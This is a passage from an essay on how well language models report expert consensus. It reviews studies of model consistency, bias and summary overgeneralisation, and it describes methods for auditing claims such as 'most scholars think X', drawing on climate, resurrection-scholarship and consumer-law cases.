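Medical ethics is closer to the questions that interest philosophers. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which a doctor must choose between two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twenty-five US physicians each answered every case once. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1, which lets their answers vary.

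The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70% of their votes. But in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Its answers were no more likely to vary when the physicians were split (the average correlation was −0.005). The temperature setting that Shi and Haupt used can't have caused this consistency.

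Repeating the same answer isn't necessarily a fault. A good doctor should probably give the same advice when seeing the same case again, and Chandak and colleagues didn't ask any physician a second time. But the results show that asking one model repeatedly doesn't reveal how doctors divide. Asking several models might reveal more disagreement, because the models weighed patients' freedom, benefit, harm and fairness differently from one another. Nobody chose them to represent the medical profession, though, so a seven-to-five split among them is weak evidence of how many doctors would agree.

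The models' explanations were more balanced than their recommendations. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. A patient might therefore read a fair account of both options and then a firm recommendation, without learning that half of doctors would advise the opposite.

The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so US doctors as a whole may be split differently. The cases also ruled out compromises and delays that doctors might use in practice. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the models' answers still recommended one option.

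PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes another medical test, a set of 750 questions from McCoy and colleagues (2025) on how doctors change their judgement when they learn something new. Each question gives a patient's case and a new fact, and asks how the fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment. According to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, models often did worse than senior trainee doctors because they were overconfident.

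### History in four languages

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 disputed statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. One statement was that the Treaty of Trianon, which gave Transylvania to Romania in 1920, was an injustice to Hungarians. Another was that the population, language and culture of Roman Dacia survived there after the Roman army left. The models included Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-20b and several from DeepSeek.

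Each model had to answer yes or no to each statement four times per language. It gave the same answer all four times in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. The models were far more consistent than coin tosses, which would all match 12.5% of the time, but in about a fifth to a quarter of cases a user who asked again could get the opposite answer. The models also sometimes said yes to a statement and then gave it a low score when asked to rate it from 1 to 10.

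Language mattered most for national disputes. The models largely agreed across languages that the wartime Antonescu government was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust in Romania. But answers in Hungarian matched the overall majority answer only 38% of the time on whether Transylvania was mostly Romanian in 1918, and answers in Russian did so 31% of the time on whether Dacia's population and culture survived.

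Cocu and colleagues had no survey of historians to compare these answers with, so the majority in their study is a majority of model answers. Some of the statements also have better evidence than others. Censuses are direct evidence of who lived in Transylvania, but no count can show whether a treaty was unjust. The prompt told models not to answer "It depends", which hides this difference.

Even without a survey, a writer can check a model's claim about consensus by asking the same question in more than one language. If the model's answer in Romanian is that most historians accept the survival of Dacia's population, and its answer in Hungarian is the opposite, at least one answer is wrong, unless the answers refer to different groups of historians. The writer could ask the model to name the group in each language.

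### Advice about faith and trust in religious sources

Models can also favour one side through their tone. For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) wrote to 20 models as a lifelong member of one religion who felt drawn to another. The messages covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. GPT 5.4 then rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

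On average, the models encouraged people to join the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than to leave them. They encouraged people to leave atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses more than to join them. Grok 4.20 treated the groups most unevenly, while Claude models tended to discourage any change. This advice doesn't match expert opinion on whether God exists, since most philosophers are atheists, but a decision to convert also involves family, community and practice.

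Advice can differ between religions without being biased, because some religions don't seek converts and some are hard to leave. Israelsen and colleagues therefore don't say which differences are justified. They used a model to rate the replies. Six people checked its ratings on 28 replies and mostly agreed with it, though its ratings of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies differed from theirs by about 0.8 points. When reporting scholarship, a model could also describe the arguments about a religion fairly but still push the reader in one direction with a warm or wary tone. A check of the percentages it gives would miss this.

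Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested which sources models rate as credible, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The first of three studies used vague New-Age statements that an earlier experiment had attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated the scientist's statements as more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models mostly rated the spiritual leader's statements higher. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most of the models rated the scientist's higher. Each version had only two statements, so other wording might produce different results.

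In Guan's second study, people became less confident in both religious and scientific beliefs when an expert who shared their belief said that how it worked was "a mystery". When models answered as those people, reported confidence fell for the scientific beliefs but hardly changed for the religious ones.

The third study did not compare the models with people. Its prompts described two villagers who forecast river levels, one who had been right 18 times out of 20 and one who had been right 10 times out of 20. Most of the models rated the better forecaster as more credible on hidden natural causes, such as why a fever kept returning, but as little or no more credible on spirits.

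These results suggest that models match the type of source to the type of claim. That is often sensible, but many religious questions belong to more than one field. Whether Jesus's tomb was empty is a question for historians as well as theologians, and a model might count different people as experts depending on whether the user wrote "resurrection" or "burial". Guan didn't test this, but a researcher could easily do so by asking the same question in both theological and historical terms.

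### How summaries lose the numbers

A model that has found a good survey can still misreport it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding: dropping a quantity, turning the past tense into the present, and turning a result into a recommendation.

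When summarizing research, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the findings in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For medical articles that also had summaries by human experts, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

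The most common change was dropping a quantity, which would turn "61 of the 84 historians who replied blamed the grain tax" into "historians blame the grain tax". Peters and Chin-Yee studied science and medicine, so their results don't show how often this happens with surveys of scholars, but the wording would change in the same way.

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while lowering the temperature reduced the odds by 76%. An instruction to copy every percentage and the number of people it is based on might work better than a general request for accuracy, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one. The models they tested are now old, but several of the newer ones did worse than older ones, so later models may still have the problem.

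### Asking how experts divide

A language model may give one answer when asked for its own view and another when asked what experts think. For example, it might favour vegetarianism but correctly estimate that about half of philosophers consider eating meat permissible. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) similarly distinguishes how far people agree with a statement about everyday beliefs from how well they predict one another's answers. It also suggests that models are more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training text. If so, a model's own view, like its use of "most scholars", may partly reflect how often writers repeat an opinion.

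No published test seems to compare models' estimates of how experts divide on interpretive questions with survey results. The closest is *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), which uses the UN climate panel's confidence levels. These levels combine evidence and agreement. The researchers collected 8,094 statements from the panel's reports, hid the labels and asked models to guess whether the confidence level of each statement was low, medium, high or very high. The best model was right 47% of the time.

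Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models on 300 of the statements.

| Who guessed the label | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Three people who were not climate experts | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Most of the models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially in statements labeled low or medium confidence. This error would lead them to overstate consensus. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason made it more confident and less accurate.

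Search nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but the panel's reports are online with the labels printed after the statements, so the model may have found the answers. Looking up the answer is what a model should do for a user when a count of expert opinion exists. Most questions in history and theology have no such count, so the score without search is more relevant to them.

Researchers have also asked models to predict how the general public will answer polls. *MindVote* (2025) gave models 3,918 social-media polls and had them estimate the percentage of votes for each answer. Experts are harder to predict in one respect, because their debates produce far less text than public debates do.

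### A test of consensus claims

A direct test would have models predict the results of a new survey of experts. Models may have seen the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey in training, so a model that correctly reports philosophers' views on moral realism may be recalling them. Researchers would need to use a survey whose results came out after the models' training ended, or collect the predictions before publishing the results. They would also have to turn off web search. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera took a similar precaution by using a model that was older than the survey they compared it with. Such precautions can matter, since Gürdal and Torul found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply on questions published just after its training ended, though Claude 3 Haiku's did not.

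The prompt should give the exact question and answer options, say whom the organisers invited and when, and ask for a percentage for each answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes two other ways to get percentages: reading the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, or having it produce a string of 30 sample answers. It cites Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), who found that asking for the percentages works best. The assigned probabilities tend to put too much weight on a few answers, much as Shi and Haupt's imitations did.

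For each question with *K* answers, the error would be

*E* = (1/*K*) Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|,

where *pₖ* is the predicted percentage for answer *k* and *qₖ* is the survey's. For a question with two answers, this is just the number of points by which the prediction missed. The philosophers' average miss in the 2009 Metasurvey, 14.79 points with "other" answers left out, gives models a rough target, but it would be fairer to have experts predict the new survey too. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) did this for researchers in language technology, who gave their own views and also guessed their field's.

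The average error doesn't show whether a model overstates consensus or creates false balance, so researchers should also record the direction of each error. The table gives an invented example with four two-answer questions. The percentages are for the more popular answer in the survey.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average error | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
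| Survey result | 90% | 70% | 60% | 52% | | |
| Model A | 97% | 84% | 74% | 65% | 12 | +12 |
| Model B | 74% | 57% | 50% | 43% | 12 | −12 |
| Always guessing an even split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 18 | −18 |

Models A and B have the same average error, and both would beat the philosophers of 2009. But A overstates how far experts agree, while B understates it and gets the majority wrong on question 4. The last row shows why a test needs lopsided questions as well as close ones. If question 4 were the only question, someone who knew nothing and guessed an even split would beat both models.

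A small error may only reflect chance or who answered the survey, so a model could lose points even if it described the whole field correctly. Repeating the test in several fields would help, because a model that predicts philosophers' views well after training on thousands of pages about their surveys might do much worse with scholars of the Qur'an.

Users rarely ask for percentages, so researchers should also put each question to the model in ordinary words, such as "What do philosophers think about free will?" People who haven't seen the survey could then read the answer and estimate what share of experts hold each view. If the model predicts 60% when asked for a number, which is close to the survey result, but readers of its prose estimate 90%, the error comes from its wording.

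## Checking a consensus claim against the literature

Nobody has polled experts on most interpretive questions, so checking a claim like "most scholars think X" means working from what they have published. That can take ten minutes with an encyclopaedia or months of reading. Ibn Taymiyyah could refute a claim of unanimity by naming one dissenter, but checking a claim about most scholars requires some kind of count, either a new one or one already published.

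### Sources that state the consensus

Wikipedia's rules don't allow an editor who has read ten historians who think X to write that most historians think X. The editor has to cite a reliable source that directly says most historians think X, or attribute the view to the historians by name. Ten works that one person happens to have read are a poor sample, and other editors can't check that person's impression. Developers could apply the same rule to a language model by requiring a citation for every "most scholars", to a source that makes the statement about scholars and not just about the subject.

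The rule catches many bad claims with little effort, but it doesn't test how the source knew. Gary Habermas, who defends the resurrection of Jesus and teaches at Liberty University, an evangelical college in Virginia, raises this problem himself in *The Minimal Facts Approach to the Resurrection of Jesus* (2012). He wonders how authors who write "most scholars hold that" could have established it, and adds that his colleague Michael Licona has found respected researchers who give conflicting estimates of the same majority.

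A statement of consensus deserves more trust if its author counted experts' views or would have preferred a different result. Timothy Gombis, for example, reports a consensus that Paul wrote only seven of the letters attributed to him, though Gombis does not share that view. Such reports can still mislead. Paul Foster found no such consensus when he polled a conference audience.

For a more thorough check, a checker could take ten recent handbooks and commentaries, by scholars of different confessions and in at least two languages, and copy out the exact wording each uses to describe expert opinion. Works that cite one another, or the same earlier survey, count as one source. If the remaining sources agree, "most" is probably safe. If the majority view in German handbooks differs from that in American ones, the claim should be limited to a narrower group of experts. The comparison takes a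 day or two and still doesn't produce a percentage.

### Counting works, including the silent ones

In stance coding, people read works and record whether each supports, opposes or takes no position on a claim. The best-known example is a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues, who collected 11,944 scientific abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Two volunteers independently rated each abstract. Their ratings initially differed about a third of the time. They then compared reasons anonymously, and another person settled the remaining disputes.

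| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses it | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |

The famous figure of 97% excludes the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. Critics have preferred to say that only a third endorsed the consensus, but this treats silence as a refusal to endorse it. Support could be anywhere from 33%, if everyone who wrote a silent abstract disagreed, to 99%, if they all agreed, and the abstracts alone can't narrow that range.

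Cook and colleagues therefore asked authors to rate their own papers, this time judging the whole paper. About 1,200 authors rated 2,142 papers. The share with no position fell from 62.5% to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the papers with a position endorsed human-caused warming. Many of the abstracts had evidently given no position because they were short. Only about one in seven of those contacted replied, but the result is still a good reason to read more than abstracts.

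Silence is harder to interpret in the humanities. A historian may leave a question alone because it seems settled, impossible to answer or risky for their career. Implied support is also unreliable evidence of agreement. In the climate count, 2,910 of the 3,896 endorsements were implicit, for example where researchers assumed in an abstract that cutting emissions would limit warming. A coder who applied that standard to Ephesians would count every article that calls the letter's author "Paul" as support for his authorship, although many scholars use the name only for convenience.

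### Tracing agreement in citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a method in 2010 that doesn't require reading the works at all. They mapped which papers on a question cite which others, and had a computer find groups of papers that mostly cite one another. Modularity measures how sharply a network divides into such groups:

*Q* = share of citations inside groups − share expected if authors ignored the groups.

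Suppose a literature has two groups of equal size. If researchers cited without regard to group, half of their citations would stay within their own group. If 90% actually do, *Q* is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If 55% do, *Q* is 0.05, and the division hardly affects whom they cite. Shwed and Bearman found that such divisions become less important as scientists come to agree, for example that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They also applied the measure to questions the public still disputed, including whether vaccines cause autism.

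The method is attractive for a question with thousands of papers but suits the humanities less well. Scholars who think Paul wrote Ephesians cite those who disagree in order to answer them, so their disagreement could look like consensus. German scholars may cite mostly each other, which could look like a division even if the whole field agrees. Citation databases also cover books poorly. Even a correct finding that scholars agree doesn't identify the view they share, so somebody still has to read the works.

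### Three-quarters of scholars and an empty tomb

Christian writers often say that about 75% of scholars accept that women found Jesus's tomb empty, as all four gospels report. The figure comes from Habermas (2005), *Resurrection Research from 1975 to the Present*. Habermas spent five years tracking more than 1,400 publications in English, French and German on Jesus's death, burial and resurrection, and compiled from them 23 arguments for the empty tomb and 14 against. He reported that about 75% of the scholars favoured at least one argument for it, and about 25% thought at least one argument counted against it.

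A scholar can favour an argument without believing its conclusion. Someone might think that the women's role in the story counts in its favour and still judge the story a legend. Someone who saw merit on both sides would belong in both groups, yet the two figures add up to 100%, which also leaves out anyone undecided. Habermas then describes the majority as embracing the empty tomb as a historical fact, so he may have sorted scholars by their overall verdict, but he doesn't state the rule he used.

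The same article gives another three-to-one figure, this one for publications. Roughly three in four held that Jesus really rose from the dead in some form, and a note limits that count to works that answer the question. The two figures are easy to confuse, and at least one critic has since merged them.

Habermas (2006), in *Mapping the Recent Trend toward the Bodily Resurrection Appearances of Jesus*, refers to more than 2,000 publications and still says that a majority accept the empty tomb. By 2012 his collection had grown to about 3,400 sources, and he had charted positions on some 140 questions in a private manuscript of more than 600 pages, most of it unpublished. He says he catalogued some sources in full detail, surveyed others briefly and only listed the rest. He also included sceptics without academic credentials, which he thinks tilted his numbers against his own side. Including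 them counts in his favour, but nobody could check whether it had that effect without the list of sources.

Habermas claims less than many people who cite him. He reserves the term "Minimal Facts" for events that nearly all scholars accept, by which he often means ninety-something per cent, and says he has never counted the empty tomb as one. Beresh (2018), in *The Empty Tomb and the Resurrection Debate*, notes that neither Habermas nor Licona regards 75% as a consensus. So a language model that cites Habermas for "a scholarly consensus that the tomb was empty" misreports him, even though Wikipedia's rule might seem to allow it.

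Much more of the material is now in print. Habermas's *On the Resurrection, Volume 3* (May 2025, 992 pages) summarises hundreds of scholarly treatments by topic, and critics have begun to compare these summaries with the originals. *A Lawyer Reviews On the Resurrection* (2026), published on the sceptics' website Internet Infidels, gives an example from the first volume. Habermas cites Bart Ehrman as agreeing that "the disciples" had real experiences that they took for the risen Jesus. Ehrman had written that some of Jesus's followers came to believe in the resurrection, and suggested elsewhere that three or four people had visions. It would be wrong to record him as supporting the broader claim. To check the 75%, though, a critic would need to know every work in the count and the label Habermas gave it.

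### What 735 books can show

In *Dataset Analysis of English Texts Written on the Topic of Jesus' Resurrection*, Alter and Slade (2021) identified 735 English books on the resurrection from about 1500 to 2020. Of these, 680 (93%) were in favour and 55 against. This doesn't necessarily mean that 75% is too low, because the article attributes 204 of the favourable books to ministers, 146 to priests and 249 to people linked to seminaries. If those groups don't overlap, clergy wrote 51% of the favourable books, and clergy and seminary people together wrote 88%. The 55 opposing books had 42 authors, 28 of them without a relevant degree.

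Alter and Slade conclude that any consensus is "wildly inflated", because most authors had a professional and personal interest in the answer. They presume that most of these authors accepted the resurrection long before they became scholars. That is plausible, but an author's job doesn't show when they began to believe. Alter and Slade acknowledge that Christians can write critically on the subject, that some sceptics are former believers, and that some authors converted after looking into it.

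Their data can't correct Habermas's figure, because they measured something different. Habermas covered books and articles published in three languages since 1975, and his 75% figure is about the empty tomb. They counted English books from five centuries that argue for or against the resurrection, including a sermon collection from 1650, which isn't evidence of what present-day scholars think. They also miscalculated the share of opponents. They report that the 42 opponents are 6.99% of all authors, but they divided by the 601 supporters alone. The correct share is 42 of 643, or 6.5%.

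The first article also gave no list of authors, though it had criticised that omission. Alter (2022), in *Evidence-Based Analysis of English Texts Written on Jesus' Resurrection*, admits this and supplies a list with each author's degrees, occupation and religion. The new count had about 775 books, 713 for the resurrection and 62 against. Readers who think a bishop's book shouldn't count can now remove it and recalculate, which wasn't possible with the 75% figure.

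Defenders of Habermas have two replies. The first, which he and Licona made years earlier, is that the facts nearly all scholars accept have the support of atheists, agnostics and Jews as well as Christians. This shows that people can accept those facts without being Christian, but the sample could still be unbalanced, as a group of 95 priests and five atheists would be. The second reply is that the argument never depended on the count. Williams (2026), in a review of *On the Resurrection, Volume 1*, notes that Habermas puts good arguments above scholarly opinion. Williams is broadly sympathetic, but still thinks that the strength of the appeal to consensus depends partly on the accuracy of the third volume, and that the controversy weakens the appeal. Habermas answered some of the criticisms in a video in October 2025.

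### Why published works are not a poll

Even a perfect count of works would measure what scholars publish, which can differ from what most of them think. Imagine 100 New Testament scholars, of whom 40 think the tomb was empty and 60 don't. The 40 care more about the question, so 18 of them each publish one work on it, compared with six of the others. Of the resulting 24 works, 75% support the empty tomb, although only 40% of the scholars do.

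The literature can also make dissent look more common than it is. A view that everyone accepts gives people little to write about, so in a small literature, five books by a single challenger could look like a movement.

A count of works can also include views that a scholar has since abandoned. Habermas describes how the German scholar Rudolf Pesch first thought that Jesus's influence before his death was enough to explain his followers' faith, and later came to think that research could establish the appearances. A count of works would include both positions. Counting only each author's latest work solves this problem and keeps prolific challengers from being overcounted, but it still misses scholars who never write on the subject.

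A count of publications supports a sentence such as "most recent works on the burial of Jesus accept the empty tomb". To write "most scholars accept it", a writer also needs evidence that people who publish on the question think like their colleagues who don't. A short questionnaire, like those on Paul's letters, would test that more directly than counting more publications.

### Recoding the law of consumer contracts

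The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which summarise the rules that American courts follow. Its draft Restatement on consumer contracts drew on six studies that counted court decisions. In one, the drafters examined 51 decisions from 2004 to 2015 to find out whether a company's privacy policy can be part of its contract with a customer. They concluded that courts were seven times more likely to say yes than no, and increasingly so.

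Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, tried to reproduce the result. The drafters had not published their data or coding method, but they gave him a partly coded list. In *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law*, he reported in 2019 that only 15 of the 51 decisions addressed the question. Courts answered yes in 11 of them, a ratio of less than three to one. Most of the rise had come before 2010, and the ratio then fell slightly.

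| | Yes | No | Share saying yes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 35 | 5 | 88% | 74% to 95% |
| Klass | 11 | 4 | 73% | 48% to 89% |

The intervals, which neither side reported, treat the decisions as a random sample of court rulings. On Klass's coding, the interval includes 50%, so the evidence doesn't quite exclude an even split.

Klass counted 24 fewer decisions in favour than the drafters did but only one fewer against, so nearly all the doubtful cases were ones the drafters had counted in favour. In some, customers had sued for invasion of privacy and the company cited its policy as a defence. The drafters took these as signs that a policy could be a contract term, but Klass did not, because the courts had relied on rules about consent from other areas of law. He also checked the cases the drafters had identified as "leading" by how often later decisions cited them,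 and found that most of those citations were for some other point. Inferring agreement from citation networks carries the same risk.

In *The Replication Crisis of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, Levitin, Kim and colleagues, eight members of the Institute, first repeated Klass's work and agreed with his reading throughout. They then recoded 186 decisions from the two largest counts without seeing the drafters' codes. Nearly two-thirds of the cases in the count on companies changing a contract's terms were irrelevant, as were nearly half of those in the count on "clickwrap", where a customer clicks "I agree". According to the full study, *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, the irrelevant cases included disputes over contracts between businesses, rulings that higher courts had overturned, and duplicates.

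The drafters replied that counting had only been a "safety check" on traditional legal analysis. In *Reporters’ Statement Concerning Research Methods*, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler conceded that they had counted one case twice, but pointed out that the critics' own figures supported the same rules. Klass had found a majority for yes, and Levitin and colleagues had found that courts enforced 89% of clickwrap agreements. Steven Weise, a lawyer who defended the draft in The ALI Adviser, added that in the six decisions that made up the other 11%, the courts had objected to something other than clickwrap itself, such as an unfair term or poor notice.

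On the direction of the law, that is a good answer. It is a weaker defence of the counts, because a check tests little if the drafters would have ignored a failure. Levitin and colleagues say that the drafters claimed to have used the traditional method only after seeing the criticism. Both sides also made concessions. Klass, in *Final Thoughts on the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, accepted the drafters' argument that judges' side remarks can be evidence of what the law is. The Institute has since published the Restatement. In an essay excerpted in Public Citizen's *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, the drafters write that the Restatement only partly reflects their ambition to base the rules on a systematic analysis of all the cases.

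Judges' positions ought to be easier to code than theologians', because judges write to decide a case and give their reasons. Even so, law professors differed by a factor of more than two in how many decisions they considered relevant. Researchers auditing works on Ephesians should expect at least as much trouble, and should settle their rules for relevance before counting.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor lists every scholarly work since 2000 on some historical question, draws 100 at random, and codes 72 as supporting a claim. Another random 100 would have given a slightly different number. With *p* = 0.72, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval:

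(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The result is about 63% to 80%. To halve the width of that range, the auditor would need about four times as many works.

The coder also makes mistakes. Suppose a check against specialists shows that the coder recognises 90% of the works that support the claim, and correctly rejects 80% of the others. The other 20% wrongly go into the "support" pile. If the true share of supporting works is *s*, the coder will report

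0.90*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) = 0.20 + 0.70*s*.

Setting this equal to 0.72 gives *s* = 0.52/0.70, or about 74%. As a check, if 74 of the 100 works support the claim, the coder finds about 67 of them and wrongly adds about five of the other 26, for a total of 72. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but they wouldn't if few works supported the claim. With a true share of 10%, the same coder would report 27%.

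Correcting the ends of the interval in the same way gives 61% to 86%, which is wider than before because an imperfect coder's labels carry less information. The interval should be wider still, since the auditor has only estimated the coder's accuracy. If the 80% came from 16 correct labels out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. That uncertainty alone would move the corrected share between about 63% and 78%.

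An auditor should also check how many of the 28 works that the coder didn't label as supporting oppose the claim and how many take no position. If ten oppose it and 18 take no position, then, before any correction, 72% of all the works support the claim, but 88% of those that take a side do. The auditor should report both percentages. If 30 of the 72 supporting works are by the same six authors, the sample has far fewer independent opinions than works, and the interval is too narrow.

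### Language models as coders

Language models could make such audits much cheaper. Few tests have measured how well they code works of history or theology, and the closest recent evidence comes from political science and medicine. A few retrieved abstracts were a poor basis for Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on consensus in biology, so an auditor should draw the sample of works from a bibliography rather than rely on the model's search.

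In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place parties and politicians from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, for instance on the role of religion in the state. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 or 0.87 depending on the version used, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. Written definitions of each scale reduced the average gap between two raters from 2.81 points to 2.50.

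A blind recoding traced about two-thirds of the widest disagreements to interpretation rather than careless errors. When a party had overthrown a government, for example, the models had the facts right but differed over whether "the regime" meant the old order or the new one. No definition could settle that without a political judgement. Coders of works on Ephesians would similarly have to decide whether a letter that a colleague wrote with Paul's approval counts as Paul's.

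High agreement among raters can hide large errors. The first version of Gara's study attached 154 of one model's 961 ratings to the wrong parties, yet correcting them raised one version of alpha only from 0.86 to 0.87. In an early pilot, having a model score from cited documents instead of from memory changed its ratings more than switching to a different model did, so coders should be given the work itself to read. Gara hasn't yet compared the ratings with those of human experts and says that agreement among models doesn't show they are right.

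Medical questions have answer keys, so researchers can measure how often models agree on a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, collected eight answers to each question from a small model, Qwen3-8B. On one medical exam, all eight answers matched from the start on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models presumably make fewer such errors, but checking for agreement wouldn't reveal those either.

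Wang and colleagues also showed the model evidence against its unanimous answer. It changed wrong answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones only 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. An auditor could similarly ask the model to find the passage that counts most strongly against its label, then label the work again. But the model kept most of its wrong answers, so this can't replace a human check.

If nine models give the same account of a book, their agreement establishes at best what its author thinks, which adds one expert to the count. If they instead answer from memory that most scholars think X, they may all be repeating one encyclopaedia article from their training data. Asking the scholars could reveal this, but adding a tenth model wouldn't.

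### A protocol for a model's consensus claims

A developer could check a model's consensus claims by working through these steps and stopping at the first one that settles the matter.

1. Put several hundred ordinary questions about history, theology and ethics to the model, and collect every sentence that implies how many experts hold a view. Include phrases such as "widely accepted" and "scholars are divided".
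2. Rewrite each claim with an exact proposition, an expert population and a date. Fix in advance what share each phrase requires.
3. Look for a survey of that population. If there is a good one, compare the claim with it and stop.
4. If there isn't, look for sources that state the consensus, and trace each back to whoever first made the judgement. If they all lead to one person's impression, the model should attribute the claim to that person. If independent handbooks contradict the claim, mark it as unsupported.
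5. For claims that matter and remain open, list the relevant works from bibliographies in more than one language. Write down the rules for relevance, keep only each author's latest work, and draw 100 at random.
6. Have two specialists who hold different views on the question code at least 50 of the works separately, without knowing what the model claimed. They should record support, opposition or no position, and copy out the passage that decided it.
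7. Have a language model code all 100 from the full text, also with passages. Use the specialists' labels to estimate its errors, correct the share and calculate the interval. If the model does badly on works that oppose the claim, have people code the rest.
8. Compare the interval with the thresholds from step 2, then publish the list of works, the labels and the passages so that a critic can recode them.

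The last step might look like this with the worked audit's corrected interval of 61% to 86%. The thresholds are one of several reasonable choices.

| The model's phrase | Share it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly all scholars" | At least 90% | Overstated consensus |
| "A large majority" | At least 75% | Undecided, so code more works |
| "Most scholars" | More than 50% | Holds for the works, not yet for scholars |
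| "Scholars are divided" | No view above 60% | False balance |

A claim that passes the audit still needs rewording, because the audit counted publications rather than experts. The model could say, "In a random sample of 100 scholarly works since 2000, about three-quarters supported this view." If the audit is inconclusive, the model can follow Wikipedia's rule and name the scholars who hold each view, without saying how many others agree with them.
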